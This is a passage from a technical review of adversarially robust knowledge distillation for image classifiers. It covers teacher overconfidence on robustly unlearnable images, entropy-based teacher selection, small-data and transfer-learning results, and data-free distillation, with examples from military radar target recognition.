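| MobileNetV2, Gowal | 46.50% | 41.47% | 41.78% | 41.95% | 44.83% | 48.29% |

Every older method in the table falls below TRADES with these teachers, and SAAD beats TRADES by about two to four points. But SAAD also averages the student's parameters over the last part of training, a known remedy for overfitting. When the researchers gave the other methods the same averaging, SAAD's lead over AdaAD with IGDM shrank from 5.59 to 2.17 points for the ResNet-18 with the Gowal teacher, so more than half of that lead came from a technique any of the methods could use. Averaging alone raised ARD from 40.79% to 46.12%.

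On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 27.58% with SAAD, 24.81% with AdaAD and IGDM, and 22.32% with TRADES. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 23.42%, 22.52% and 13.33%. The researchers class the Tiny-ImageNet teacher as ineffective, but all six older methods beat TRADES there by at least four points, which makes the teacher effective by the definition they use for CIFAR-10. Only the CIFAR results therefore support the claim that SAAD helps when a teacher is ineffective.

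Choosing a better teacher still helps the student more than choosing a better loss. AdaAD with IGDM reached 53.45% with the Chen WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher and the ResNet-18 as the student, three percentage points above SAAD with either of the more robust teachers. SAAD is mainly useful to developers who cannot choose their teacher. It also needs about 26 GB of graphics memory, compared with under 5 GB for ARD, because its attack runs through the teacher. An approximation that replaces repeated backward passes through the teacher with a single pass makes SAAD about four times as fast as AdaAD, but ARD is nearly four times as fast as SAAD even with this approximation.

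### Images that small networks fail to learn

The SAAD experiments connect confident labels with overfitting, but they don't explain why confidence should hurt when the label is correct. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, the same two researchers, Lee and Chung (2026), argue that the trouble comes from training images the student can't learn robustly.

To find these images, they trained 60 CIFAR-10 models of each architecture, using six training methods (standard adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers) with ten random starts each. They attacked each model at its peak robust accuracy, using ten steps of PGD on the training images. They called an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 models misclassified it under this attack, and learnable if all 60 classified it correctly.

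| Network | Unlearnable: all 60 wrong | Learnable: all 60 right | All ten wrong, standard adversarial training | All ten wrong, Chen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

Almost 18% of the training set is unlearnable for the MobileNetV2, compared with about 3% for the WideResNets. The two totals for WideResNet-34-10 also appear in the CIFAR-100 results, so one pair may be a copying error, but the WideResNet-28-10 shows the same drop. The number of unlearnable images also depends on the perturbation budget, rising for a ResNet-18 from 38 at 2/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255.

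Lee and Chung conclude that small networks cannot represent the features that larger ones use to recognise these images. But large networks may instead be memorising the hard images before they reach their peak, rather than recognising them by robust features. With the Chen teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 still fails on 9,682 images, hardly fewer than a ResNet-18 does. The number of failures falls steeply only with the other training methods. The counts alone aren't enough to decide between the two explanations.

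A test with shuffled labels gives clearer evidence that these images do harm. Lee and Chung gave the unlearnable images random labels and trained a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. The network eventually fitted almost all of the random labels, even under attack, and its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, test accuracy dropped badly. The network had evidently learned almost nothing from the correct labels of the unlearnable images that helped it on new images.

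They also found that overfitting removed the network's safety margin against attack on some images, while leaving its ability to recognise the objects in them largely intact. About 10% of the test images withstood attack when robustness peaked during standard adversarial training but not at the end. The final network still classified more than 95% of these images correctly without the attack.

### The two-feature model

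Lee and Chung then built a simplified mathematical model in which they could prove the effect. Each image belongs to one of two classes, labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and consists of several patches. One patch carries a signal of strength α that reveals the class, and the rest contain random noise. The signal points in a direction **u** in learnable images and a different direction **v** in unlearnable ones.

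The student is a small network with weight vectors **w**ᵣ. Its activation function is cubic, so its output simplifies to a sum of cubes over all weight vectors and patches:

$$f(X)=\sum_{r}\sum_{p}\langle \mathbf{w}_r,\mathbf{x}_p\rangle^3$$

A positive output means class +1. Lee and Chung represent limited capacity by keeping every weight vector at right angles to **v**, so the student cannot detect that signal. They then compare two teachers that are both confident and correct on learnable images. The "good" teacher cannot detect **v** either and gives each class a probability of one half on unlearnable images. The "bad" teacher uses **v** and is confident and correct on those images too, which makes it the better classifier.

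The harm follows from the gradient. Let *t* be the teacher's output and *s* the student's, each multiplied by *y* so that a positive number means the right answer, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns an output into a probability. For one image, training pushes the student's output towards the correct class with a force of

$$\sigma(t)-\sigma(s)$$

On an unlearnable image, the student starts with *s* close to 0, so σ(*s*) is about 0.5. With the good teacher, *t* = 0, so the force is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the student has nothing to correct. With the bad teacher, σ(*t*) is almost 1, so the force is about 0.5 and the student has to raise its output. It can respond only to the noise in the image, so it memorises that image's noise patterns.

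The student learns **u** early and memorises noise later, because many images share **u**, while each noise pattern occurs in only one. The cubes also make a weak response grow slowly at first. Robust accuracy can therefore rise as the student learns **u** and then fall as it memorises noise, as is usual in robust overfitting.

The damage then spreads to images the student had learned to recognise. Once the student has memorised a noise pattern, small changes to many pixels along that pattern add up to a large change in its output. An attacker can add the pattern to the noise patches of a new image and outweigh the signal.

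### What the theorem proves and assumes

The theorem states that the student's error under attack on new learnable images tends to zero with the good teacher but is at least about one half, no better than guessing, with the bad teacher. Standard adversarial training gives the same two outcomes, depending on whether the training set contains unlearnable images. The bad teacher's very confident soft labels are almost hard labels, so distilling from it amounts to standard adversarial training. This agrees well with the SAAD experiments, where ARD with the Gowal teacher came within 0.1 points of standard adversarial training.

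The proof needs conditions that real images do not meet:

- Each patch must contain at least about *N*² numbers, where *N* is the number of training images. For 50,000 images that is 2.5 billion, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.
- The number of unlearnable images can grow only with the logarithm of the patch size. Ignoring constants, that allows about 20 of them in the same example, against the 5,217 that Lee and Chung counted for a ResNet-18.
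- The signal must be stronger than the perturbation budget, and the budget must exceed the typical size of the noise in each pixel.
- The good teacher's guarantee covers a limited training time, though one long enough for the bad teacher's student to fail.
- During training, the attack may alter only the signal patch. In the test it may alter everything.

Lee and Chung present the last condition as favourable to the student, which would make failure under it stronger evidence. But it could instead disadvantage the student, because real adversarial training also attacks the parts of an image that carry no signal, which should discourage a student from relying on noise there.

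Experiments suggest that the effect doesn't depend on meeting the theorem's exact conditions. Lee and Chung simulated their model with 200 images and only 100 numbers per patch, far below what the theorem requires. As they raised the share of unlearnable images, the bad teacher's student still reached 100% robust accuracy in training, but its robust accuracy in testing fell sharply, while the good teacher's student stayed robust in testing.

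They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, replacing up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. A ResNet-18 taught by the Gowal network overfitted more as the share of unlearnable images increased. One taught by the Chen network stayed stable even at 20%. Its robust accuracy on the training images never reached 100%, so it seems not to have fitted the unlearnable ones.

### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

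The theory leads to a simple rule, which is to pick the teacher that is least certain about the images the student cannot learn. A developer doesn't need 60 models to apply it:

1. Adversarially train one network of the student's design without a teacher, and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy.
2. Attack the training images with ten steps of PGD against this network and collect those it gets wrong.
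3. Show the altered versions of these images to each candidate teacher and average the entropy of its outputs.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Lee and Chung distilled 19 CIFAR-10 teachers from RobustBench into ResNet-18 students. The teachers' entropy correlated above 0.9 with the students' robust accuracy, while the teachers' own clean and robust accuracy predicted little. Results were similar when TRADES replaced standard adversarial training in the first step.

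The choice of teacher affected robustness more than the choice of distillation method. With a Gowal WideResNet-70-16 teacher, whose average entropy was 0.059, five methods produced students with 38.40% to 43.91% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a Chen teacher, whose average entropy was 1.882, the same methods reached 48.66% to 52.73%, and clean accuracy was also slightly higher.

Stopping earlier would have removed much of this difference. Between their peak and the end of training, the low-entropy teacher's students lost 7.23 points on average, and the other students lost 0.53. The two groups finished 12.5 points apart under PGD-20. Adding back the losses gives a gap of about 5.8 points at their peaks. A developer who keeps each student's best checkpoint, judged on separate validation images, would avoid about half of the harm. The other half is already present at the peak, so late memorisation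 explains it less well.

The rule also matters less when the attacks are weaker. Students of four teachers with entropies from 0.198 to 1.906 differed in robust accuracy by almost 14 points at an attack budget of 8/255, but by only 2 points at 2/255. This fits the theory, since hardly any images are unlearnable at the smaller budget.

The correlation may be confounded by a teacher's overall uncertainty. A teacher that is unsure about hard images may be less sure about all images, in which case entropy on the unlearnable set would be no more useful for choosing a teacher than entropy over all training images. Lee and Chung compare their rule with choosing by accuracy, but not with choosing by this overall entropy. The two Chen networks, which are among the best teachers, were themselves trained with softened labels.

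### Using the student to refine the teacher

Instead of choosing another teacher, a developer can change the current one. *CARD* describes a three-stage method that uses the trained student to do this. The student first trains with an ordinary method such as AdaAD. It then stays fixed while the teacher trains for 20 epochs to match some of the student's outputs. Finally, the same student trains for another 30 epochs with the refined teacher.

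In the middle stage the teacher minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{\mathrm{inv}})\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

where *q* is the student's output and λ a fixed weight. The image *x*_adv is altered so that the teacher's output moves as far as possible from the student's answer on the clean image. The image *x*_inv is altered in the student's favour, to make the correct class more likely. The second alteration is there because the student makes mistakes, and the teacher shouldn't copy them.

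A theorem shows that if the student is right and its probability for the correct class exceeds the next highest by *m*, the teacher will also be right as long as the KL divergence remaining between them after copying is below *m*²/2. For a student output of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), *m* is 0.45 and the limit is about 0.10. The theorem does not show that refinement makes the teacher better overall.

One cycle of CARD raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 12 comparisons, which covered two datasets, two students, two teachers and two base methods. The gains were small, ranging from 0.03 to 0.85 points and averaging 0.41. A second cycle, tried in three cases, changed accuracy by −0.04, 0 and +0.12 points.

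These results provide little evidence about harmful teachers, because CARD's two CIFAR-10 teachers were already helping their students. They scored 53.77% and 54.33% under AutoAttack, lower than any of the 15 teachers in the SAAD experiments. Refinement might make an overconfident teacher less certain where the student struggles, because the teacher learns from the student's answers. But it might instead make the teacher more certain, because *x*_inv is designed to make those answers more confident. Measuring the teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images before and after refinement would show which effect occurs.

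### Where the explanations differ

The SAAD paper and Lee and Chung's theory both attribute the harm to labels that are too confident on images the student finds hard. They aren't independent evidence, since the same two people carried out both studies, largely with the same teachers and the same student. They differ in what a developer can measure before distilling a student. The share of attacks that transfer predicts a student's robustness about as well as entropy on the unlearnable images does, but measuring it requires distilling a student from each teacher, whereas the entropy rule requires only one small network trained without a teacher.

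Both accounts also imply that IAD corrects for the wrong fault here. IAD trusts the teacher more when the teacher gives the correct class a high probability on the altered image, whereas SAAD gives those images less weight. IAD is meant to guard against a teacher's wrong predictions, but the Gowal and Bartoldson teachers are overconfident in correct ones. With the Gowal WideResNet-28-10 as teacher, IAD's ResNet-18 student reached 40.70%, no better than ARD's.

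Capacity still matters in Lee and Chung's theory, but in a different way. The student's capacity determines which images it cannot learn, and the teacher's size matters only if it makes the teacher confident about those images. The theory attributes that confidence to features the student cannot learn, but these can't be the only cause. In one of their experiments, a ResNet-18 learned from another ResNet-18 trained earlier. A teacher taken from the peak of its training reduced the student's overfitting, while one taken from the end, after it had overfitted, made the student's overfitting worse. Both teachers had the same capacity as the student, so the later one was presumably confident because it had memorised the images.

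The source of the teacher's confidence may not matter to the student, because the teacher affects the student's gradient only through its labels. If so, a developer might be able to fix a bad teacher by softening its labels, for example with a higher temperature, which would take far less compute than training a new teacher. To test whether the unlearnable images cause the problem, the developer could soften the labels on only those images, then compare the result with softening the labels by the same amount on an equal number of learnable images.

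## Does the student inherit robustness when it has few training images?

We found no published experiment that trains robust students on progressively fewer images, whether photographs or radar images, and then attacks them. The best available evidence, from theory and experiments on related questions, suggests that a student with few images could inherit some of its teacher's robustness if the teacher learned from many. If the teacher had no more images than the student, distillation can probably add little.

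### Who is short of images

Suppose a developer has only 30 images of a new air-defence vehicle. The teacher has to learn from the same images as the student, so its soft labels can only contain what a large network can extract from them. Adversarial training on so few images would probably produce a poor teacher.

The student is more likely to inherit robustness if an organisation with a large archive trains the teacher, then gives the student's developer the network and a small sample of images. The teacher's parameters then reflect thousands of images missing from the student's training set, and its soft labels transfer some of that information. This situation is probably less common than it sounds, because the organisation could usually run the distillation itself on the full archive. It arises mainly when the organisation cannot share the archive or the archive no longer exists.

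A developer may well face a mixture of the two, with a teacher that has learned from many images of other vehicles but only a few of the new one. Most research covers none of these situations. According to *Out of Thin Air* (2023), robust distillation is usually done with both the robust teacher and its original training data available.

### Why robustness takes more images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a robust classifier can need far more training images than an ordinary one. Their simplified model has two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each image has *d* pixels and consists of a fixed class pattern θ plus random noise:

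$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here *g* is independent Gaussian noise in each pixel and σ sets its strength. The pattern's strength is typically about 1 per pixel, but σ can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of *d*, so in large images the noise can hide the pattern in any single pixel.

Averaging the training images, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier with one weight *w* per pixel. The predicted class of a new image is the sign of the weighted sum of its pixels. With high probability, a single training image is enough for an error of at most 1% on unaltered images. The weights from one image are mostly noise, but over thousands of pixels the noise contributions largely cancel, while the pattern's contributions add up to about *d*.

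An attacker can prevent this cancellation. Moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. With *n* training images, averaging shrinks the noise in each weight to about σ/√*n*, so as long as noise dominates the weights, the attack removes about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \approx \varepsilon\, d\, \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The classifier survives if this is smaller than the pattern's contribution, *d*, which requires *n* to be at least about ε²σ². With σ at its largest, this gives the scaling in Schmidt and colleagues' theorem:

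$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

They also prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√*d* / log *d* images, any classifier has an error of almost one half under attack, which is no better than guessing.

A radar image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 pixels, so √*d* is 128. The theorem covers budgets up to a quarter of the class pattern's typical strength, and at that limit ε²√*d* is only 8. The number of images needed is 8 times an unspecified constant, so it could be much higher or lower. The theorem therefore does not imply that a robust classifier needs 128 images where an ordinary one needs a single image. The budget is relative to the class pattern, not the pixel range, so a pixel budget such as 8/255 cannot be used directly as ε. Real radar images also depart from the theorem's assumption of a fixed pattern plus independent noise, because a vehicle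 looks different from each angle.

In this model, increasing the image size from 128 by 128 to 256 by 256 pixels doubles the number of training images needed for robustness, while one image is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

The lower limit applies to every procedure that turns *n* images into a classifier, including training a teacher on *n* images and then distilling a student on the same images. Distillation therefore cannot avoid the limit when the two networks share a small dataset. The theorem does not cover a teacher trained on other images, because that teacher brings in information that the student's images do not contain. This is the clearest theoretical reason to be more hopeful about a teacher trained on plentiful data.

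The limit does not apply to all kinds of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analyse images in which every pixel is either −1 or +1. A filter that rounds each pixel to the nearer value undoes any alteration smaller than 1, so one training image is again enough. A similar filter greatly reduced the number of training images needed on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Radar images have many grey levels, so they probably behave more like CIFAR-10.

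Schmidt and colleagues tested the theory by adversarially training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under PGD-20 than to reach the same accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did.

On the full CIFAR-10 set, a wide network resisted almost every attack on its training images but only 47% of attacks on test images. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small for much better results. Robust accuracy has since risen to 73.71% under AutoAttack for the Bartoldson teacher. This doesn't refute their argument, because developers can train on more than the original 50,000 images. A student with few training images is also likely to suffer more from robust overfitting.

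### What a soft label adds to a scarce image

With ten classes, a soft label contains nine independent numbers, since the ten probabilities must add up to one. That is still little information about a large network. If the teacher were as simple as the classifier above, with two classes and one weight per pixel, each soft label would reveal one weighted sum of the pixels. Working out all 16,384 weights exactly would then take 16,384 independent images. An approximate copy is enough for a student, but it will still differ from the teacher on some inputs.

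Querying the teacher on altered copies of an image, as well as the original, can supply more soft labels without new photographs. AdaAD and CGARD do this, so they might have an advantage over ARD and RSLAD when images are scarce, although nobody seems to have checked. Copies within a budget of 8/255 stay close to the original, so they only show how the teacher responds around that one view of the target. If all 30 images show a vehicle from the front, the student does not learn from the teacher how to recognise it from the side.

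Images of other targets might partly make up for the shortage of training images. In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student trained only on digits other than 3 recognised most 3s after they corrected its bias. They measured accuracy on unperturbed images, though, and robustness might not transfer in the same way.

The flips and crops that Goldblum and colleagues used in clean distillation show how much extra views of the same photographs can help. They also tested each kind of view separately, again with a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10:

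| Extra views | Student, PGD-20 | Student, clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.05% | 75.76% |
| Flips only | 35.39% | 76.24% |
| Crops only | 37.31% | 76.31% |
| Flips and crops | 38.21% | 76.86% |
| Adversarial examples made against the teacher | 38.33% | 76.76% |

Flips and crops together added 6.16 points of robust accuracy but only 1.10 points of clean accuracy. (The caption in Goldblum and colleagues' paper names a WideResNet teacher, but the scores match those of their ResNet-18.) The adversarial examples slowed training considerably and added almost nothing.

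This result suggests that a shortage of views reduces robustness more than clean accuracy. But the student had all 50,000 photographs in every row, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with 500. A new crop of a photograph the student has already seen also adds less information than a new photograph of the same object from another side.

### Ordinary distillation with fewer images

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) measured how dataset size affects ordinary distillation, without attacks, in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher on a full dataset. For each fraction of that dataset, they then trained two identical students, one on class labels and one on the teacher's soft labels. The gains below are in percentage points of clean accuracy.

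| Share of the teacher's images | CIFAR-100, class labels | Gain from soft labels | CIFAR-10, class labels | Gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44% | 9.77 | 56.92% | 4.74 |
| 10% | 35.36% | 25.46 | 74.20% | 6.01 |
| 20% | 53.21% | 16.72 | 78.82% | 4.80 |
| 40% | 65.66% | 8.75 | 82.35% | 3.26 |
| 100% | 74.42% | 2.12 | 85.43% | 1.53 |

Distillation helps most when the student has 10% of the training images. On CIFAR-100 that is about 50 images per class, and the distilled student reaches 60.82%. A student trained on class labels would need two to four times as many images to match this. At 2%, or about ten images per class, soft labels still help, but the student reaches only about 22%. The gain is small with the full dataset, where the teacher has no more images than the student.

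Spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes added at most 0.6 points on either dataset, so the benefit must come from what the teacher has learned about particular images and classes rather than from softer labels as such.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also tested teachers that had been trained on many images of other things. They took networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large photograph collection, and refitted only the last layer on a small target dataset. With 1,020 photographs of 102 kinds of flower, a student trained on the teacher's soft labels reached 41.37%, compared with 35.84% for one trained on class labels. Both were far below the teacher's 86.60%. With 75,750 photographs of food, distillation lowered the student's accuracy by 6.75 points, probably because the teacher was weaker than a student trained on class labels.

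A shortage of images can also change which teacher is best. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (Park, Yeom and Lee, 2026) distilled a wide and a narrow ResNet-34 into separate ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-100. The narrow teacher had 1/63 as many parameters as the wide one, and its accuracy was 67.44%, against 79.71%. With 90% of the training images, the wide teacher's student was 3.49 percentage points more accurate. With only 10%, the narrow teacher's student was 15.56 points more accurate, at 62.49% against 46.93%.

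The wide teacher put nearly all the probability on the correct class, while the narrow one gave more to similar classes. To test whether the scores or the ranking of the classes mattered more, Park and colleagues built hybrid labels from the two teachers. Replacing only the wide teacher's scores with the narrow teacher's raised the student's accuracy by 8.18 points when it had 10% of the images. Replacing only the ranking raised it by 3.82 points.

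Very confident labels also harmed students in the experiments on robust teachers. Lee and Chung's rule of choosing a teacher that is uncertain about hard images might therefore matter even more when there are few training images. However, Park and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks on their students, and Lee and Chung did not vary the dataset size.

When developers can choose the images for a small training set, Park and colleagues' results suggest that easy and varied ones work best. Keeping hard images helped most when few images were removed, but keeping easy ones helped most when 90% were removed. Among images of similar difficulty, picking those with the most varied teacher outputs gained up to 1.2 points over a random choice, while picking those with the most similar outputs lost up to 2.1. Easy images may have another advantage in robust distillation, since a small network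 seems to learn almost nothing useful from images it cannot classify robustly.

### Starting from robust features

In transfer learning, a developer reuses a trained network's feature extractor (all the layers except the last) for a new task. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, tested whether robustness survives this. They froze the feature extractor of an adversarially trained network and fitted a new last layer on clean images from the new task. For comparison, the last column gives the robust accuracy of a network adversarially trained on the new task's images.

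| Robust source | Target | Budget | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, adversarial training on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 45.84% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | The other half | 8/255 | 58.48% | 15.86% | – |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 29.54% |

With a non-robust source network, accuracy under attack was nearly zero. Robust features therefore transfer to classes the source network wasn't trained on, though on CIFAR-10 they give less than half the robustness of adversarial training on the target images.

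Shafahi and colleagues then reduced the number of CIFAR-100 images per class and compared the frozen ImageNet features with adversarial training from scratch and with adversarial fine-tuning of the robust ImageNet network. When each class had very few images, the frozen features gave the best clean and robust accuracy. As the number of images grew, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust.

This experiment comes closest to the question of those described here, and it supports the idea that a network can gain robustness from plentiful images of other objects. But the final network was as large as the source, a ResNet-50, so the result does not show how much robustness a small student would keep.

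Another of their experiments uses a form of distillation. They retrained the whole network on CIFAR-10 but penalised it when its features moved away from those of the robust source:

$$L\big(q(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\|z(x)-z_0(x)\|_2$$

Here *z*(*x*) is the retrained network's feature vector for a clean image, *z*₀(*x*) is the source's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With almost no penalty, clean accuracy was 89.07% and robust accuracy 0.61%. At λ = 0.005, they were 79.35% and 17.61%. Training on clean images of the new task was enough to preserve the robustness that frozen features give, and clean accuracy was about seven points higher than with frozen features. However, the network started as a copy of the source and only had to retain its robustness, whereas a small student with a different design starts with none.

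A developer could get around this by first distilling a robust student on plentiful images of other vehicles, then freezing its feature extractor and fitting a new last layer on the few images of the new target. None of these studies tried this sequence, but each step works separately on photographs.

*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that robust source networks gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary ones after fine-tuning on few images. But in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments with full target datasets, robust sources gave lower clean accuracy. The advantage may therefore depend on the number of images and which layers the developer retrains.

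*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2019) found that transfer from an adversarially trained network produced far less robustness than an adversarial form of meta-learning. Meta-learning trains a network on many small recognition tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In the adversarial form, an attacker alters the images that the network has to classify in each task. The finding held for every algorithm tested with five images per class from Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs.

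In *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples* (2022), a student distilled from a separate teacher, trained without adversarial examples, had almost twice the clean and robust accuracy of one distilled from itself. After further improvements, the method reached 44.28% under AutoAttack with one image per class and 52.90% with five, both within a point of its clean accuracy. The drop is much larger in the CIFAR results at 8/255, so these scores are not comparable with those of ARD. The study didn't vary the size of the student.

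### Images without labels

Developers sometimes have plenty of images but few labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used a model to label the extra images, then trained a robust network on all of them. They added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 and beat the best earlier robust accuracy by more than 5 points. On SVHN, adding extra images without their labels gave a gain of 4 to 10 points, within a point of the gain from using the correct labels.

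They also proved that unlabelled images close the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model. A classifier built from very few labelled images is already accurate on clean images, so it can label the unlabelled ones with few mistakes. Averaging over all the images then removes the noise that an attacker would exploit from the classifier's weights.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 21.7%, which is over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images.

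*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (Yang and Kong, 2023) combines this idea with distillation, using a teacher trained on a few labelled and many unlabelled images. With labels for 4,000 CIFAR-10 images (8%), the method achieved clean and robust accuracy comparable to adversarial training with every label. The network still trained on the other 92% of the images, so the experiment tested a shortage of labels, not of images.

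RSLAD and AdaAD need no class labels once the teacher exists, so robust distillation is well suited to unlabelled images. This would help a military that has hours of drone footage and too few people to label it, but it would not help much with a new vehicle that appears in almost none of the footage. The 500,000 photographs in Carmon and colleagues' experiment came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from, so they probably resembled the test images more closely than old footage would resemble a new target.

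### An experiment that would answer the question

Radar researchers have studied small datasets, but mostly for clean accuracy. *SAR ATR Method with Limited Training Data via an Embedded Feature Augmenter* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports 75.34% accuracy on MSTAR with five images per class and 99.63% with 220, and uses "robustness" to mean stable accuracy as the number of images falls. *Causal SAR ATR with Limited Data via Dual Invariance* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) argues that a network trained on few radar images easily links each image to its background noise. Lee and Chung attribute fragility under attack to memorised noise, so a small radar dataset may reduce adversarial robustness even where clean accuracy stays high.

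A direct test could start with CIFAR-10, where strong teachers already exist:

1. Choose one robust teacher trained on the full dataset, preferably one that is uncertain about hard images, and keep it fixed.
2. Take one network design in three widths, so that the students differ only in size.
3. Draw balanced subsets of 10, 50, 250, 1,000 and 5,000 images per class, with each subset containing the smaller ones, and repeat the draw three times.
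4. Train every student on every subset twice, once with the teacher and once by adversarial training alone, using the same number of parameter updates each time. With a fixed number of epochs, students with fewer images would also get less training.
5. Measure clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set.

Testing with PGD alone could overstate robustness here, because a network that fits a small dataset perfectly may mask its gradients. Shafahi and colleagues saw this when they added five layers on top of non-robust ImageNet features. The network's robust accuracy was 6.61% under PGD but zero under an attack whose loss does not flatten.

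The design needs 90 training runs. Goldblum and colleagues needed 41 hours to train one MobileNetV2 on a single 2019 consumer graphics card. At that rate, all 90 runs would take about 3,700 hours on one card, or roughly five days on 32.

If distillation improves robustness more when there are fewer training images, soft labels reduce the data needed for robustness, as they do for clean accuracy. If students of all three widths are equally robust at 50 images per class but differ at 5,000, the shortage of images limits robustness at 50, where a bigger chip would not help. Retraining the teacher on each subset would also test the case where both networks learn from the same small dataset. For radar, the teacher could train on all of MSTAR's roughly 270 training images per class and the students on 5 to 100 of them.

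## Can generated images replace missing ones?

Generated images can partly replace missing ones. On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 students trained only on generated images have reached roughly 55% to 75% of the robust accuracy that the same network gets from robust distillation on real photographs. They do much worse on their weakest classes than on average.

### Why the images may be missing

A developer may have a robust teacher but none of the images it was trained on. Mansourian and colleagues give privacy, transmission problems and legal constraints as the usual reasons. In target recognition, the images may be classified, belong to an ally or no longer exist. A trained network is often easier to hand over than its data. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Facebook's DeepFace, which was trained on 4 million confidential face images.

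Data-free distillation is for cases where the images' owner cannot run the distillation either, for instance when a new drone needs a smaller student years after the image archive is gone. Public images of similar objects can also replace the missing ones, but according to *Out of Thin Air*, results get drastically worse as those images become less like the originals. Similar images are much harder to find for radar pictures of military vehicles than for everyday photographs.

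### Recovering images from the teacher

Nayak and colleagues provided early evidence that robustness can transfer from teacher to student through synthetic images. Their method needs no generator. It uses the teacher's parameters to estimate which classes resemble each other, then draws a plausible soft label, such as 80% tank, 15% armoured carrier and 5% truck. It then starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the teacher outputs that label. The student trains on thousands of these images, called data impressions, by ordinary distillation, without adversarial examples.

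The table shows accuracy under PGD. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Data | Robust teacher | Its student | Student of a non-robust teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.00% | 54.38% | 3.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.41% | 39.81% | 9.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.53% | 24.92% | 15.24% |

Some robustness clearly came from the robust teachers, but on CIFAR-10 the robust teacher's student was less than ten points ahead of the other student. The scores may also be too high. The MNIST student scored 86.10% under a one-step attack, 74.01% under an iterated version of it and 54.38% under PGD, so AutoAttack might well have lowered its score further. Melis and colleagues' student, distilled on clean photographs, scored only 0.52% under AutoAttack.

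### A generator that looks for disagreement

Later methods train a third network, the generator, which turns random numbers into images. The teacher stays fixed, while the generator and the student take turns learning. In *Out of Thin Air*, one round works as follows:

1. Draw random numbers and a class *y*, and let the generator make an image *x̂* from them.
2. Show *x̂* to the teacher and the student. Update the generator so that the teacher recognises class *y* but the student disagrees with the teacher.
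3. Make fresh images with the updated generator and run PGD on them to get altered copies *x̂*′.
4. Train the student to match the teacher's soft labels on the altered copies.

*Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (2021) describes this kind of training as a contest in which the generator is trained to increase the difference between teacher and student, and the student is trained to remove it. The generator may produce any image, whereas PGD can change each pixel of that image by at most 8/255.

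With *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, both at temperature τ in the second term, the generator minimises

$$\lambda\,L\big(p(\hat{x}),y\big)-(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\tau}(\hat{x})\,\|\,q^{\tau}(\hat{x})\big)$$

The first term favours images that the teacher confidently assigns to class *y*, and the second favours images on which the student does not yet match the teacher. Without the second term, the generator could keep making easy images from which the student learns nothing new. Without the first, it could drift towards noise, for which the teacher's labels mean little.

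Two formulas set the balance during training, where *C* is the number of classes:

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{C\cdot\text{teacher's average confidence}},\qquad \tau=\max\big(1,\;C\cdot\text{average confidence gap}\big)$$

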